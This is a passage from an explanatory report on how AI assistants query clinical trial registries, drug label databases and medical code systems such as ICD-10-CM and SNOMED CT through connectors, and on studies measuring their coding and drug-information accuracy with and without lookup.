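# Safety and validation of AI assistants connected to trial registries, drug databases and medical coding systems

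## How AI assistants query registries, drug databases and code systems

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can search medical databases while answering a question. When a clinician or researcher asks something in ordinary language, the assistant can query the US registry of clinical trials, for example, and base its answer on the records it retrieves. It does this through a connector, a program that lets an assistant send requests to an outside database and read the results. Both companies released connectors for official health data in 2026, intended for users including pharmacists, medical coders and trial coordinators.

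An assistant's language model learned from a fixed body of text, so it can give the wrong code or repeat a drug warning that the manufacturer has since rewritten. A lookup lets the model work from the authoritative source instead, which is the body or database whose record settles the question, such as the official label for a drug warning. But a lookup has several steps, and the model performs most of them, so an answer can be wrong even when the database is correct.

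### The sources and their users

A trial registry is a public list of medical studies that gives each study's design, who may take part and whether it is still recruiting. The National Library of Medicine (NLM), part of the US National Institutes of Health, runs the largest one, ClinicalTrials.gov. It holds more than 500,000 studies from 221 countries and territories, according to Anthropic's user tutorial *Using the ClinicalTrials.gov Connector in Claude*. Trial sponsors (companies, universities, public agencies) write and submit the entries themselves. Each study in the registry has a unique identifier, made up of the letters NCT and eight digits. Trial coordinators and patients search the registry for studies the patients might join. Drug companies use it to follow the drugs their rivals are developing, and people who write trial protocols use it to look up which outcomes earlier studies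 measured.

Drug information is spread across several sources. DailyMed, another NLM site, publishes the labels that manufacturers submit to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where a pharmacist can find the official wording of a warning. RxNorm, also from NLM, gives every ingredient, brand and strength an identifier and links related ones, so that pharmacy and hospital software can match the same product. It does not establish the right dose or whether one product may replace another, as OpenAI's help page *Using Healthcare Public Data in ChatGPT and Codex* notes. The FDA's openFDA service provides recalls and adverse event reports for people who study drug safety, though a report does not prove that the drug caused the event.

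ChEMBL and DrugBank mostly serve research. The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) maintains ChEMBL, which records how strongly compounds act on biological targets. Chemists use it to look for new drugs. DrugBank began at the University of Alberta, and a Canadian company of the same name now maintains it. It combines chemical data with clinical data such as drug interactions, and both researchers and makers of clinical software use it.

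Code systems turn diagnoses and procedures into short strings that computers can sort and count. The National Center for Health Statistics, part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, maintains ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, maintains the companion set of hospital procedure codes, ICD-10-PCS. Medical coders put both on insurance claims, and epidemiologists use them to count disease. A diagnosis code has three to seven characters. The short ones, such as E11 for type 2 diabetes, are mostly headings, and Anthropic's *Using the ICD-10 Connector in Claude* warns that only the fully specified codes beneath such headings are valid for billing.

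SNOMED CT is much finer-grained and is used mainly in patient records. SNOMED International, a non-profit whose members are countries, maintains it. When doctors and nurses enter a problem in an electronic record, they pick SNOMED CT terms, usually without seeing the concept IDs behind them. The OMOP vocabulary is for research across many hospitals. OHDSI, an international network of researchers, maintains it and maps codes from ICD, SNOMED CT, RxNorm and other systems onto one set of standard concepts, so a team can write a study once and run it on data that different hospitals coded in different ways.

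### How a model reaches a database

A model with no connection to a registry, drug database or code system can answer only from memory. Researchers measure the accuracy of those answers with a closed-book test, in which they ask for a code or a drug fact, allow no lookup, and compare the reply with the official record. The test gives a baseline, but on its own it provides little evidence about an assistant that can search.

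Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is one way to give a model records it lacks. Software first fetches relevant records, often by comparing the wording of the question with stored text, and the model then answers from them. In the simplest version, the model has no part in the search, so if the software fetches the wrong record, the model can at best detect that it does not match the question.

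The model does more of the work when it uses a connector. Each connector offers one or more tools, and the model receives a short specification of each. A typical specification, from *Icd Tools* by Zitnik Lab, a research group at Harvard Medical School, has a name (ICD10_get_code_info), a plain English description of what the tool returns, and a list of parameters. A tool call is one request from the model to the connector, with its parameters and its reply. The model writes the request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the reply to the text the model is working from. The model can then answer or make another call. Claude's connector for ClinicalTrials.gov has six tools. One searches by condition, drug, place, sponsor, phase or recruitment status, and another takes an NCT number and fetches the full entry, including eligibility criteria and outcome measures.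 Answering a question about who may join a trial usually requires both, in that order.

Claude's connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. MCP specifies how a connector lists its tools and how requests and replies are formatted, so a developer can build a connector once and use it with many assistants. MCP does not guarantee that the data are correct or that the model picked a suitable tool.

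The standard also does not determine who runs the connector. The software firm deepsense.ai reports in *MCP Connectors for Healthcare and Life Sciences Data Sources* that it built the connectors for ICD-10, ChEMBL and ClinicalTrials.gov in Claude's official directory. A trial search in Claude may therefore involve one company's model, another company's connector and a government library's registry. Anthropic's *Connectors directory* distinguishes "verified" connectors, which the company reviews for security, reliability and compatibility, from "community" connectors, which have passed automated checks but not an in-depth review. Both kinds work the same way once a user has connected them. A hospital still has to test the search itself to find out whether it works well.

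### One question, step by step

Suppose a pharmacist in Boston has a patient who has just arrived from London with a salbutamol inhaler. The pharmacist asks an assistant for the current label warnings on salbutamol, which American labels call albuterol. OpenAI suggests a similar use in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), where a pharmacy team confirms a drug's latest label and warnings in DailyMed.

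The model has to interpret the question before searching. If a pharmacist asks for the current US label for a salbutamol inhaler, the model must match salbutamol to albuterol, the US name for the same ingredient, and find the right country, dosage form and version. It can get any of these wrong. It might choose levalbuterol, a closely related drug with its own label and a different strength per puff, or ignore the word "current" and accept an old version of the label.

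The model must then choose which tools to use. A sensible plan is to confirm the drug's name in RxNorm and then fetch the label from DailyMed. If the model stops at RxNorm, it has the right name but no warnings. If it searches openFDA's adverse event reports instead, it finds reports of suspected harm when the pharmacist wanted the label's official wording. The model may also skip the lookup and answer from memory, in prose that looks much the same. Sometimes it has no alternative, because installing OpenAI's plugin does not connect the apps inside it. OpenAI notes that the plugin can appear available even when an administrator has left those apps disabled, so a pharmacist who sees it on the screen cannot conclude that the answer came through DailyMed.

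Once the model has a tool, it fills in the parameters. The ClinicalTrials.gov search tool expands medical synonyms, so either "albuterol" or "salbutamol" might work for the inhaler. A tool that matched the literal string would need "albuterol", and a search for "salbutamol" could return nothing. If the tool requires an identifier, the model may supply one from memory instead of copying it from RxNorm's response. Filters can cause errors that are harder to see. If a researcher asks for all trials of a drug and the model adds the status "recruiting", the results will omit completed trials without showing that the filter removed them.

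The reply may be empty, incomplete or old. According to OpenAI, an empty reply has at least three possible causes: the source holds no matching record, the provider is temporarily down, or the provider is limiting requests. Unless the connector passes on a clear error message, the model cannot distinguish these cases and could report "no warnings found" when the server was down, which is dangerous.

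Outdated data is harder to detect than missing data. Claude's ICD-10 connector reads a stored copy of the codes, which both Anthropic and deepsense.ai's *ICD-10 Codes Connector* describe as the 2026 set. CMS sends its Medicare contractors a complete new file of diagnosis codes every year, and the latest applies to services from October 1, 2026. According to the American Osteopathic Association, that update added 190 codes, revised four and deleted 30. A stored copy not replaced by that date would lack the new codes and still accept the deleted ones, and no error message would reveal the problem.

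A DailyMed search for albuterol returns many labels because each manufacturer files its own. Some are for inhalers, others for tablets or nebulizer solutions. Some products combine albuterol with a second drug, such as the steroid budesonide, and their labels carry steroid warnings that do not apply to albuterol alone. The model has to select the label for the right product, and if it just takes the first result, it may well get the wrong one.

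After retrieving the right label, the model writes the answer. It can still omit a warning for brevity, mix in details from a British leaflet in its training data, or understate a warning. For example, albuterol inhalers occasionally tighten the airways instead of opening them, which can be life-threatening. A summary that described this as "some wheezing" would mislead the pharmacist even though the lookup had worked.

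A useful citation gives provenance, a traceable link from the statement to the record, field and version it came from. DailyMed numbers the versions of each label, so a citation can be this precise, and OpenAI advertises that its connectors let teams work with specific fields, identifiers and versions. A link to the drug's general page is not precise enough. A link to a real label that does not contain the statement is worse, because a busy reader may take the link itself as proof.

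An early mistake is also hard to detect from the final answer. If the model chose levalbuterol at the start, every later step can still work correctly. The call succeeds, the label is current, the summary is faithful, and the citation opens the source page. A colleague who checks the answer against the cited label will find no error. They would have to return to the pharmacist's question to notice that the label is for a different drug.

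### Nonexistent and wrong but valid identifiers

Many of the problems in this chain come from identifiers, which fail in two ways. In the first, the model produces a nonexistent identifier, meaning one that is not in the official release. For example, a model trained on both the World Health Organization's ICD-10 and the American ICD-10-CM could easily put E11.7 on an American claim. ICD-10 uses that code for type 2 diabetes with multiple complications, but the 2026 release of ICD-10-CM does not include it.

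A wrong but valid identifier is a real identifier for a different drug, disease or trial from the one meant. For example, E10.9 is the code for type 1 diabetes without complications, so it is wrong for a patient with type 2. An NCT number with two digits swapped is another example if it belongs to a different study.

Software can catch nonexistent codes by searching the official list. Claude's ICD-10 connector has a tool for this, which Anthropic's *ICD-10 Codes* lists as validate_code. Such a check can reject E11.7, which does not exist, and flag E11 as a heading that should not be sent to an insurer. E10.9 passes because it is a valid code, even if the patient has a different disease. To catch that error, a person or a program has to compare the meaning of the code with the diagnosis in the record. A falling count of nonexistent codes is therefore weak evidence of accurate coding, because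 a lookup should remove most of them anyway and the count leaves out the errors that a lookup is least likely to fix.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have released

In January 2026 Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare and extended an earlier package for the life sciences. Claude for Healthcare included connectors to ICD-10 codes, Medicare's coverage policies and the National Provider Identifier (NPI) Registry, the US list of identification numbers for doctors and health organisations. The life sciences package gained connectors to ClinicalTrials.gov, ChEMBL, the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, and several research platforms. Anthropic made the new connectors generally available to Claude subscribers, from individuals on Pro and Max plans to large organisations, but the one for the trial-software company Medidata works only for certain Medidata customers.

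OpenAI followed on September 1, 2026 with the Healthcare Public Data plugin, a bundle of nine apps for official sources. It is available to organisations that use ChatGPT for Healthcare or have an Enterprise workspace set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Eligible US clinicians can also install it in ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free to them.

| Source | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
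|---|---|---|
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Yes | Yes |
| PubMed (research literature) | Yes, from an earlier release | Yes |
| Medicare coverage policies | Yes | Yes |
| NPI Registry | Yes | Yes |
| ICD-10 codes | Yes | No |
| ChEMBL | Yes | No |
| DailyMed | No | Yes |
| RxNorm | No | Yes |
| openFDA | No | Yes |
| DrugBank, SNOMED CT, OMOP vocabulary | No | No |

OpenAI's two remaining apps cover Medicare payment data and quality measures for healthcare facilities. The pharmacist's question therefore suits OpenAI's set, and a question about a billing code suits Anthropic's. The table counts only dedicated connectors. Anthropic's January list also included ToolUniverse, a library of more than 600 scientific tools that gives Claude access to further sources.

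A connector can also cover less than users might expect from its name. Claude's connector for Medicare coverage deals with Part B, which pays for doctors' services and for drugs given in a clinic. According to Anthropic's *Using the CMS Coverage Connector in Claude*, it leaves out hospital stays under Part A and the lists of prescription drugs under Part D, so users can't use it to find out whether Medicare will pay for an ordinary prescription at a pharmacy.

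All nine of OpenAI's apps are read-only, so the assistant can search a source but cannot change it. A faulty lookup does harm when someone acts on the answer. Search queries are sent outside the organisation, and OpenAI tells users not to include names, birth dates, record numbers or other identifying details. The company also logs every app call, and organisations can inspect these logs. Auditors can use them to check whether a lookup took place, which the wording of an answer does not reliably show.

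On June 30, 2026, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Science, a research application for paying subscribers that draws on more than 60 scientific databases, including ChEMBL. It also offers a connector to ClinicalTrials.gov. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), a second "reviewer" agent checks the output for incorrect citations and numbers it cannot trace. This check covers the final steps of the process, so it would help with a mismatched citation but probably less with a question that the first agent had misread.

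OpenAI's next release, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, came on November 16, 2026. Pennic (2026) reported in *HLTH26* that the company added more than 20 healthcare plugins, including the clinical reference UpToDate Expert AI, a connector from the medical terminology company IMO Health, and a medical coding product from PenguinAI. The release also introduced agents that work inside patient records and insurers' websites by clicking and typing, as staff would. In one simulated task Pennic describes, an agent read a child's fracture notes and weight log and drafted ibuprofen dosing instructions for the caregiver. It left the instructions unsent and the chart note unsigned for a clinician to approve.

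## Tests of medical coding, with and without lookup

Medical coding is convenient for measuring what lookup adds, because researchers can give a model the same test with and without a search tool. Codes that are valid but wrong are the hard ones to score, because someone has to decide which code was right, and experts often disagree.

### Coding from memory

An early test without lookup used one of the simplest coding tasks. In 2024 Ali Soroush and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, collected more than 27,000 diagnosis and procedure codes from a year of routine care. They gave several language models the description of each code and asked for the code. GPT-4 did best, but it matched only 33.9% of the ICD-10-CM codes exactly, according to Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024). It matched 45.9% on ICD-9-CM, the older American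 diagnosis codes, and 49.8% on CPT, the codes American doctors use to bill for procedures. Some of its errors were close. For "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction", it returned the real code for "nodular prostate", which leaves out the detail about obstruction.

Those models are long out of date, but a later one had similar trouble. Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, tested five chatbots on 300 discharge summaries, the reports hospitals write when patients leave. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons step by step before answering, named the main diagnosis correctly in 90% of cases but gave the right ICD-9 code in only 45.3%. Part of the gap may be due to scoring, because the software accepted any diagnosis close in meaning to the recorded one. Even so, the model evidently identified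 many diseases whose codes it could not produce from memory.

The same weakness affects research on drug safety in large populations. Study protocols in this field list the codes that define which patients took a drug and which suffered the outcome, so a wrong list changes who counts as a case. Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, asked models to reconstruct the design of 46 such studies from Europe and the United States. On the European protocols outside the DARWIN EU network, GPT-4o scored a median of 4 out of 5 for relevance on eight of nine design questions, such as how to define the follow-up period. The models did much worse on codes. The best agreement with a protocol's own list was 28.6%, by DeepSeek-R1 on ATC, the World Health Organization's drug classification, followed by GPT-4o's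 22.2% on HCPCS, a set of American billing codes. For RxNorm and SNOMED CT, agreement was near zero in several settings.

Agreement this low means that a researcher would have to rebuild the lists before using them. A list that differs from the protocol's is not always wrong, though, because competent researchers may define the same outcome more or less broadly. Zhang and colleagues tested the models without lookup, and they recommend curated dictionaries and rule-based checks for this part of the work.

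Extra training can help a model memorize far more of a code list. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on 74,260 pairs of ICD-10 codes and descriptions. Exact matches rose from under 1% to 97%. On real clinical notes, after more training on variations in wording, 69.2% of answers matched exactly and 87.2% fell in the right category. Recalling a code from its description is evidently much easier than choosing one from a doctor's note.

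*Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports a similar gain on synthetic notes, measured by F1. This score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's codes that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct codes that the model found), so it is low if either is low. Training raised the F1 of Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta, from 0.18 to 0.70 for exact ICD-10-CM codes. The score was 0.86 when the model only had to find the right category. A model trained in either way still goes out of date when the next official version of the codes is released.

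### SNOMED CT with and without retrieval

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, both from memory and with retrieval, in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to link phrases in discharge summaries to SNOMED CT concepts. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The test set was 68 of the dataset's 272 summaries. Its reference answers contain 24,087 links, about 350 per summary, because they cover routine blood tests and body parts as well as diagnoses.

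The researchers tested each model in four settings. In the marked-phrase setting, they supplied the phrases and the model only had to give the codes. In the end-to-end setting, the model also had to find the phrases and state the exact characters where each one began and ended. Language models count characters badly, and F1 in this setting was between 2% and 16%. In the mention setting, instead of counting characters, the model quoted each phrase and noted which occurrence it meant, and software then located it. In the retrieval setting, the model quoted phrases in the same way but chose their codes from search results.

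Without retrieval, 11% to 19% of the codes that the models wrote did not exist in the US release of SNOMED CT. The range was 19% to 55% when each distinct code was counted only once. For example, if a model writes the right code for hypertension 18 times and two different nonexistent codes once each, the nonexistent codes make up two of its 20 outputs (10%) but two of its three distinct codes (67%). The per-output rate is relevant to a hospital that codes whole notes, while the per-distinct-code rate is closer to what a researcher would face when compiling a list of distinct codes.

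Wrong but valid codes were more common than nonexistent ones. In the marked-phrase setting, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the reference code for 45% of phrases, a nonexistent code for 14%, and a real code that differed from the reference for 41%. GPT-5.2 gave a real but different code for 56%. Many of these codes were probably close to the reference code.

Short abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, most often led to nonexistent codes. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a separate system for laboratory tests. For MCV, it gave the correct LOINC code in some places and the code for tumour size in others. All three models also gave codes from national or company extensions of SNOMED CT, including those of Britain's National Health Service and the American health company Kaiser Permanente. Another 4% to 5% of distinct codes had once been valid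 but were now inactive.

Retrieval removed nearly all the nonexistent codes. It worked in three steps:

1. The model listed the phrases in the note without giving any codes.
2. Software turned each phrase into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, compared it with the formal name of every concept in the index, and returned the five closest.
3. The model chose one of the five, or answered with a row of zeros if none fitted.

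GPT-5.2 then produced no nonexistent codes, and each Claude model produced one. But F1 fell from 44–61% in the mention setting to 19–23%.

| Model and setting | Nonexistent, per output | Nonexistent, per distinct code | F1 | Character overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, mention | 13.6% | 28.3% | 55.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2, retrieval | 0% | 0% | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, mention | 10.9% | 24.9% | 61.2% | 9.0% |
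| Claude Opus 4.6, retrieval | 0.003% | 0.02% | 22.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mention | 17.8% | 34.5% | 44.1% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retrieval | 0.003% | 0.02% | 22.1% | 14.1% |

According to Born and colleagues, retrieval stops a model from inventing codes but makes it miss more concepts. A plausible reason for the misses is that the right concept was often not among the five candidates. This is likely with abbreviations, because the search compared a few letters such as "RDW" with formal names such as "Atelectasis (disorder)" and ignored the rest of the note. A human coder would see from the neighbouring blood results that RDW is a measurement of red cells. The researchers always used five candidates and did not try to optimise the search.

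The fall in F1 may be smaller than it looks, though. When the researchers marked the phrases for it, GPT-5.2 gave the right code for 30% of them. In the mention setting, where it had to find the phrases itself, its recall was 45%. A harder task should not produce a higher score, so the mention scores may give credit for finding a phrase even when the code is wrong. Character overlap, in the last column of the table, by contrast rose with retrieval for all three models. It takes all the characters that the model or the reference assigns to a concept, calculates the share on which they agree, and averages this over concepts. The evidence that retrieval removes nonexistent codes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes the models miss concepts. Recall with retrieval was still poor, at about 25% or less.

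The authors also have a conflict of interest. All seven work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival coding product, and they re-annotated the test data with that product. They then filtered the results with a small Claude model, which removed 13% of the new links. They acknowledge that this process favours their own system, which scored an F1 of 90%. For the abbreviation "Creat", for example, the original answer was "Creatinine measurement" and the new one is "Creatinine measurement, serum", so a model that gave the original answer would now be marked wrong. The prompts also asked for medications, which the reference answers leave out, so a model could lose precision by following its instructions. These problems do not affect the counts of nonexistent codes, which depend only on the official release.

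A better comparison for the general models is KIRI, an open-source program that won the original competition on this dataset. It looks phrases up in a dictionary, so it cannot produce a code from outside SNOMED CT, and it reached an F1 of 78%. KIRI had an advantage because it was trained on summaries annotated in the same way as the test set, but its score shows that a system restricted to existing codes can still find most of the concepts.

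### What a check digit can catch

A program can check the format of a SNOMED CT identifier without any database. Each identifier has 6 to 18 digits. The last is a check digit calculated from the others, and the two before it show the type of item identified, with 00 for an international concept. Born and colleagues report that in most settings more than 99% of the invented codes had the wrong check digit. Their conclusion gives a much lower figure, about a third, for all format errors together, but their detailed results support the higher one. For example, 24.9% of the distinct codes from Claude Opus 4.6 in the mention setting did not exist, and 24.8% broke the format rules.

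SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* sets out the method. A program reads the identifier from right to left and keeps a running value that starts at 0. It replaces each digit using a table that changes with the digit's position, then looks up the running value and the replacement in a second table to get the new running value. For a valid identifier, the final running value is 0. The second table describes how the ten symmetries of a regular pentagon combine. The order of combination matters, which helps the method detect swapped digits.

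The code for atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, is 46621007. The table below shows the check applied to this code and to 46631007, which has one wrong digit.

| Position from the right | Digit | Replacement | Running value, 46621007 | Running value, 46631007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 (altered: 3) | 5 (altered: 3) | 0 | 7 |
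| 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 7 |

At position 1, for example, the digit 0 becomes 1, and the second table gives 6 for the pair 7 and 1. The calculation ends at 0 for the real code, which passes, and at 7 for the altered code, which software can reject immediately.

The designers chose this method to catch human typing errors. It detects any error in a single digit and any swap of neighbouring digits, but misses 2% to 3% of typing errors overall, mostly added or dropped digits. It offers less protection against a number that a model has made up. Only one final digit is correct for any string of leading digits, so a random guess passes one time in ten. A search of the official release would catch the made-up numbers that pass.

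Neither test can detect a wrong but valid code. The original competition data contained one, in a radiology report that mentioned "parenchymal infiltrates", meaning abnormal patches in the lung tissue. The annotation linked "infiltrates" to 231287002, Infiltration (procedure), which is something a clinician does to a patient. The re-annotated version uses 409609008, Radiologic infiltrate of lung (disorder). Both identifiers pass the check-digit test, and both are in the official release. SNOMED International explains in *SCTID Representation* that the digits of an identifier give no information about the concept's meaning.

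### Letting the model write the search

The retrieval in Born's study searched for the phrase as written in the note. A model with a connector can first work out what the phrase means. In *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025) used MCP to build such a connector for the OMOP vocabulary. If the term is "CP", the model interprets it as "chest pain", searches for those words in Athena, OHDSI's search service, reads the candidates and selects one. The prompt forbids the model to make up concept IDs and requires it to give a reason for its choice.

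Their first test used 48 medication terms. Without the tool, the model got none right. Five of its IDs did not exist, and the other 43 belonged to a different concept from the one the model named. With the tool, all 48 were valid. How many errors a validity check catches depends on the code system. A check for nonexistent IDs would have caught only five of the 48 errors here, whereas a format check would have caught nearly all the invented SNOMED CT codes in Born's study. The likely reason is that OMOP concept IDs are ordinary numbers with no check digit, and so many are in use that a guess often matches a real concept.

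The 48 out of 48 is also a narrower result than it may appear. Ahn and colleagues counted a success whenever the system returned an existing concept ID, regardless of whether the concept suited the term. They measured suitability in a wider test, with 150 terms for drugs, procedures and measurements from the research database of UTHealth in Houston. Human experts had already mapped these terms for real use. Other experts then rated the old and new mappings as completely wrong, usable or optimal. For the 142 terms that both the humans and the system had mapped, the ratings were as follows:

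| Rating | Model with tool | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Completely wrong | 12 | 35 |
| Usable | 31 | 16 |
| Optimal | 99 | 91 |

The model made about a third as many serious errors as the humans, but 12 of its 142 mappings (8.5%) were completely wrong, even though they used valid IDs. In an OMOP database, one wrong mapping can affect every patient record that contains the term.

The comparison has weaknesses. The evaluators co-wrote the paper and do not report being blinded to which mappings came from the model. Each rated a different half of the terms, so their agreement could not be measured. The figures also leave out eight terms that the humans could not map. The system returned a valid ID for all eight, which the paper counts as a success. But if the vocabulary has no suitable concept for some of them, the system should have returned nothing for those terms.

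Models are poor at returning no code when none fits. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), which has about 1,300 categories and is popular with family doctors. The researchers took 437 expressions that Brazilian users had typed into a search engine for the codes, ran a search on each, and asked the models to choose from the results. The prompt told the models to leave the answer empty if no result was good enough. They seldom did, and most picked a code even when the search had found nothing relevant.

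In the same study, taking the first search result without using a model gave an F1 of 0.804. The best model, GPT-4.5, raised this to 0.874 when it was given 100 results. GPT-4o scored 0.765 with ten results, which was worse than using no model. Most models gave almost no invalid codes. When de Almeida and colleagues counted only the cases where the search had found a relevant code, the best score was 0.892, so some errors came from the model's choice and would remain even with a perfect search.

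These scores are far above those in Born's retrieval setting, which may be partly because of the text being searched. The Brazilian index held 73,563 entries, including everyday words and acronyms as well as official titles. An abbreviation has much less to match in an index of formal names. The tasks also differ, since choosing among 1,300 broad categories for a short expression is easier than coding every phrase in a hospital summary.

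Mount Sinai's researchers used a different kind of index in a follow-up to their 2024 test. They gave nine models the doctor's notes from 500 emergency visits. Each model described the diagnosis in words, and software found ten similar descriptions among more than a million hospital records, along with how often each diagnosis occurred. The model chose its final answer from these. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* reports that all the models did better with this step, and many did better than the doctors who had coded the visits. Emergency physicians and two AI systems judged the codes without knowing who or what had assigned them. The test covered only the main diagnosis of patients who went home from the emergency department, so it left out the long, complicated cases that are hardest to code.

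Lookup can also reduce accuracy if the model cannot handle the extra text. Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, tested small models that a clinic could run on its own computers without patient data leaving the building. Retrieval helped the models find some ICD-10-CM codes they had missed before, but the retrieved records often filled the models' limited input space, and overall accuracy fell.

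### Scoring against human coders

All these scores treat some human or automatic judgement as the right answer, and that judgement can be wrong. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* cites earlier studies in which professional coders agreed with one another on as few as 60% to 80% of complex cases. Reported error rates ranged from 3% to 30%. A model that matches 75% of one coder's answers on such cases may agree with that coder about as often as a colleague would. De Almeida and colleagues found errors of this kind in their own reference answers. For "uso de droga" (drug use), two codes seemed reasonable, one for recreational use and one for a substance abuse disorder, but the dataset accepted only one of them. They noticed the problem when they read one model's written reasoning.

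The mix of cases also affects a coding system's score. South Australia's public hospitals are validating CODEXA, a system that suggests diagnosis and procedure codes to human coders. Its developers trained a specialised language model on 500,000 hospital episodes rather than using a general chatbot. In an internal report from August 2026, its F1 was 71% across all cases. That figure includes many kidney dialysis visits, which are so uniform that the hospitals code them automatically. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* reports that without these visits, F1 fell to 57.9% on about 32,000 complex episodes. A hospital comparing two coding systems would need to test them on the same kinds of patients.

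### A proof that every code exists

A developer can guarantee that a system never assigns a nonexistent code. *Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) proves this for a system that codes hospital notes in ICD-10. A language model and a set of stored rules propose codes, and each code must then pass five checks.

The proof uses only one of them. The format check accepts only codes in the official codebook, and the system assigns only codes that have passed every check, so every assigned code is in the codebook. The argument is correct, and it would hold for any model, however bad, because it depends only on the filter at the end.

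The proof does not show whether the code fits the patient, because the format check does not use the patient's note. A program that assigned the type 1 diabetes code E10.9 to every patient in a hospital would satisfy the proposition.

The other four checks are meant to establish fit. They look for evidence in the note, negation, signs that a condition is in the past, and pairs of codes that the ICD-10 rules do not allow together. If a note reads "No evidence of pulmonary embolism on CT scan", the negation check should block the code for pulmonary embolism. But the checks for evidence, negation and timing rely on word patterns and estimates of similarity, which can fail on unusual phrasing, so Yu makes no formal claim that the assigned codes are right.

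In the main results of a test on 5,000 hospital notes, 88% of the system's codes were correct, and the other 12% were real codes that did not match the patient's record. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper contradicts itself in several places. Its abstract gives the share of correct codes as 92%. For one version of GPT-4, it reports that 90% of the codes were correct and 18% did not exist, which adds up to more than 100%. It also reports that 8% of codes were nonexistent after Yu switched off only the negation check, although the proof rules this out as long as the format check is running. Yu works for Zyter|TruCare, a health software company. The system's knowledge base covered 1,500 of the more than 70,000 codes in ICD-10-CM, so the test gives little evidence about rarer diagnoses.

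## Tests of drug information answers

An answer about a drug can be right in one respect and wrong in another, whereas a medical code either matches the diagnosis or does not. Doximity, an American company that runs an online network for doctors, reports that about 30% of the questions to its AI assistant are about drugs.

### What a drug answer must get right

An answer has to be about the right drug, and similar brand names make this harder. Tavist is clemastine and Tavist ND is loratadine, two different allergy drugs. In *DrugRAG*, Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues (2025) found that several models repeatedly confused the two.

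A dose belongs to a particular use and a particular kind of patient, and a number without these is easy to misread. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes errors in software that extracted doses from the label text in openFDA. Pattern matching found numbers in the right format but recorded maintenance doses as maximum doses and adult doses as children's doses. The researchers therefore had a language model determine whether each number was a dose of this drug (not a rate, an increment or another drug's dose), whether it was the complete dose, whether it was a maximum, a maintenance dose or something else, and which patients it was for.

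Checking against the source text can introduce errors. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) reports on small models that read prescriptions on a phone. After the model listed the drugs, a separate step checked each dose against the nearby text. That step caused seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named drugs. In one case it changed atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, from one dose a day to two, because it searched 50 characters in each direction and reached the line for metformin, which the patient took twice daily.

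The answer must also rest on the authoritative source, which for a warning is the label, and on the current version of it.

### DrugAudit

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) introduces DrugAudit, a test that scores the fact and the source separately. Its questions come from eight databases: FDA labels; ChEMBL; the Orange Book, the FDA's list of approved products; FAERS, the FDA's collection of adverse event reports; LiverTox, on liver injury; PharmGKB, on genes and drug response; SIDER, on side effects; and DrugCentral, a general drug compendium. Some questions require a single number, and others require combining sources. For 917 of the 3,772 questions, the database has no answer, and a system should recognise this.

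The researchers compared seven systems. Two were modes of their own agent, DrugClaw, which has connectors to 57 sources. In linear mode, it plans a search, runs it and answers. In graph mode, it also links the records to the claims they support, rates whether the evidence is sufficient, and may search again, with the open web as a last resort. The other agents were Biomni, DeepEvidence and ToolUniverse, the tool library on Anthropic's January list. All five agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The last two systems were GPT-5-mini and the larger GPT-5, both without tools.

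Two language models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, graded the answers against the reference. A correct answer earned 1 point, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The table gives the average score from the Llama judge, two citation scores and the share of questions each system declined to answer.

| System | Correctness | Primary source | Citation faithfulness | Declined |
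|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no tools | 0.268 | 0.817 | 0.815 | 74.3% |
| GPT-5, no tools | 0.401 | 0.714 | 0.825 | 54.5% |
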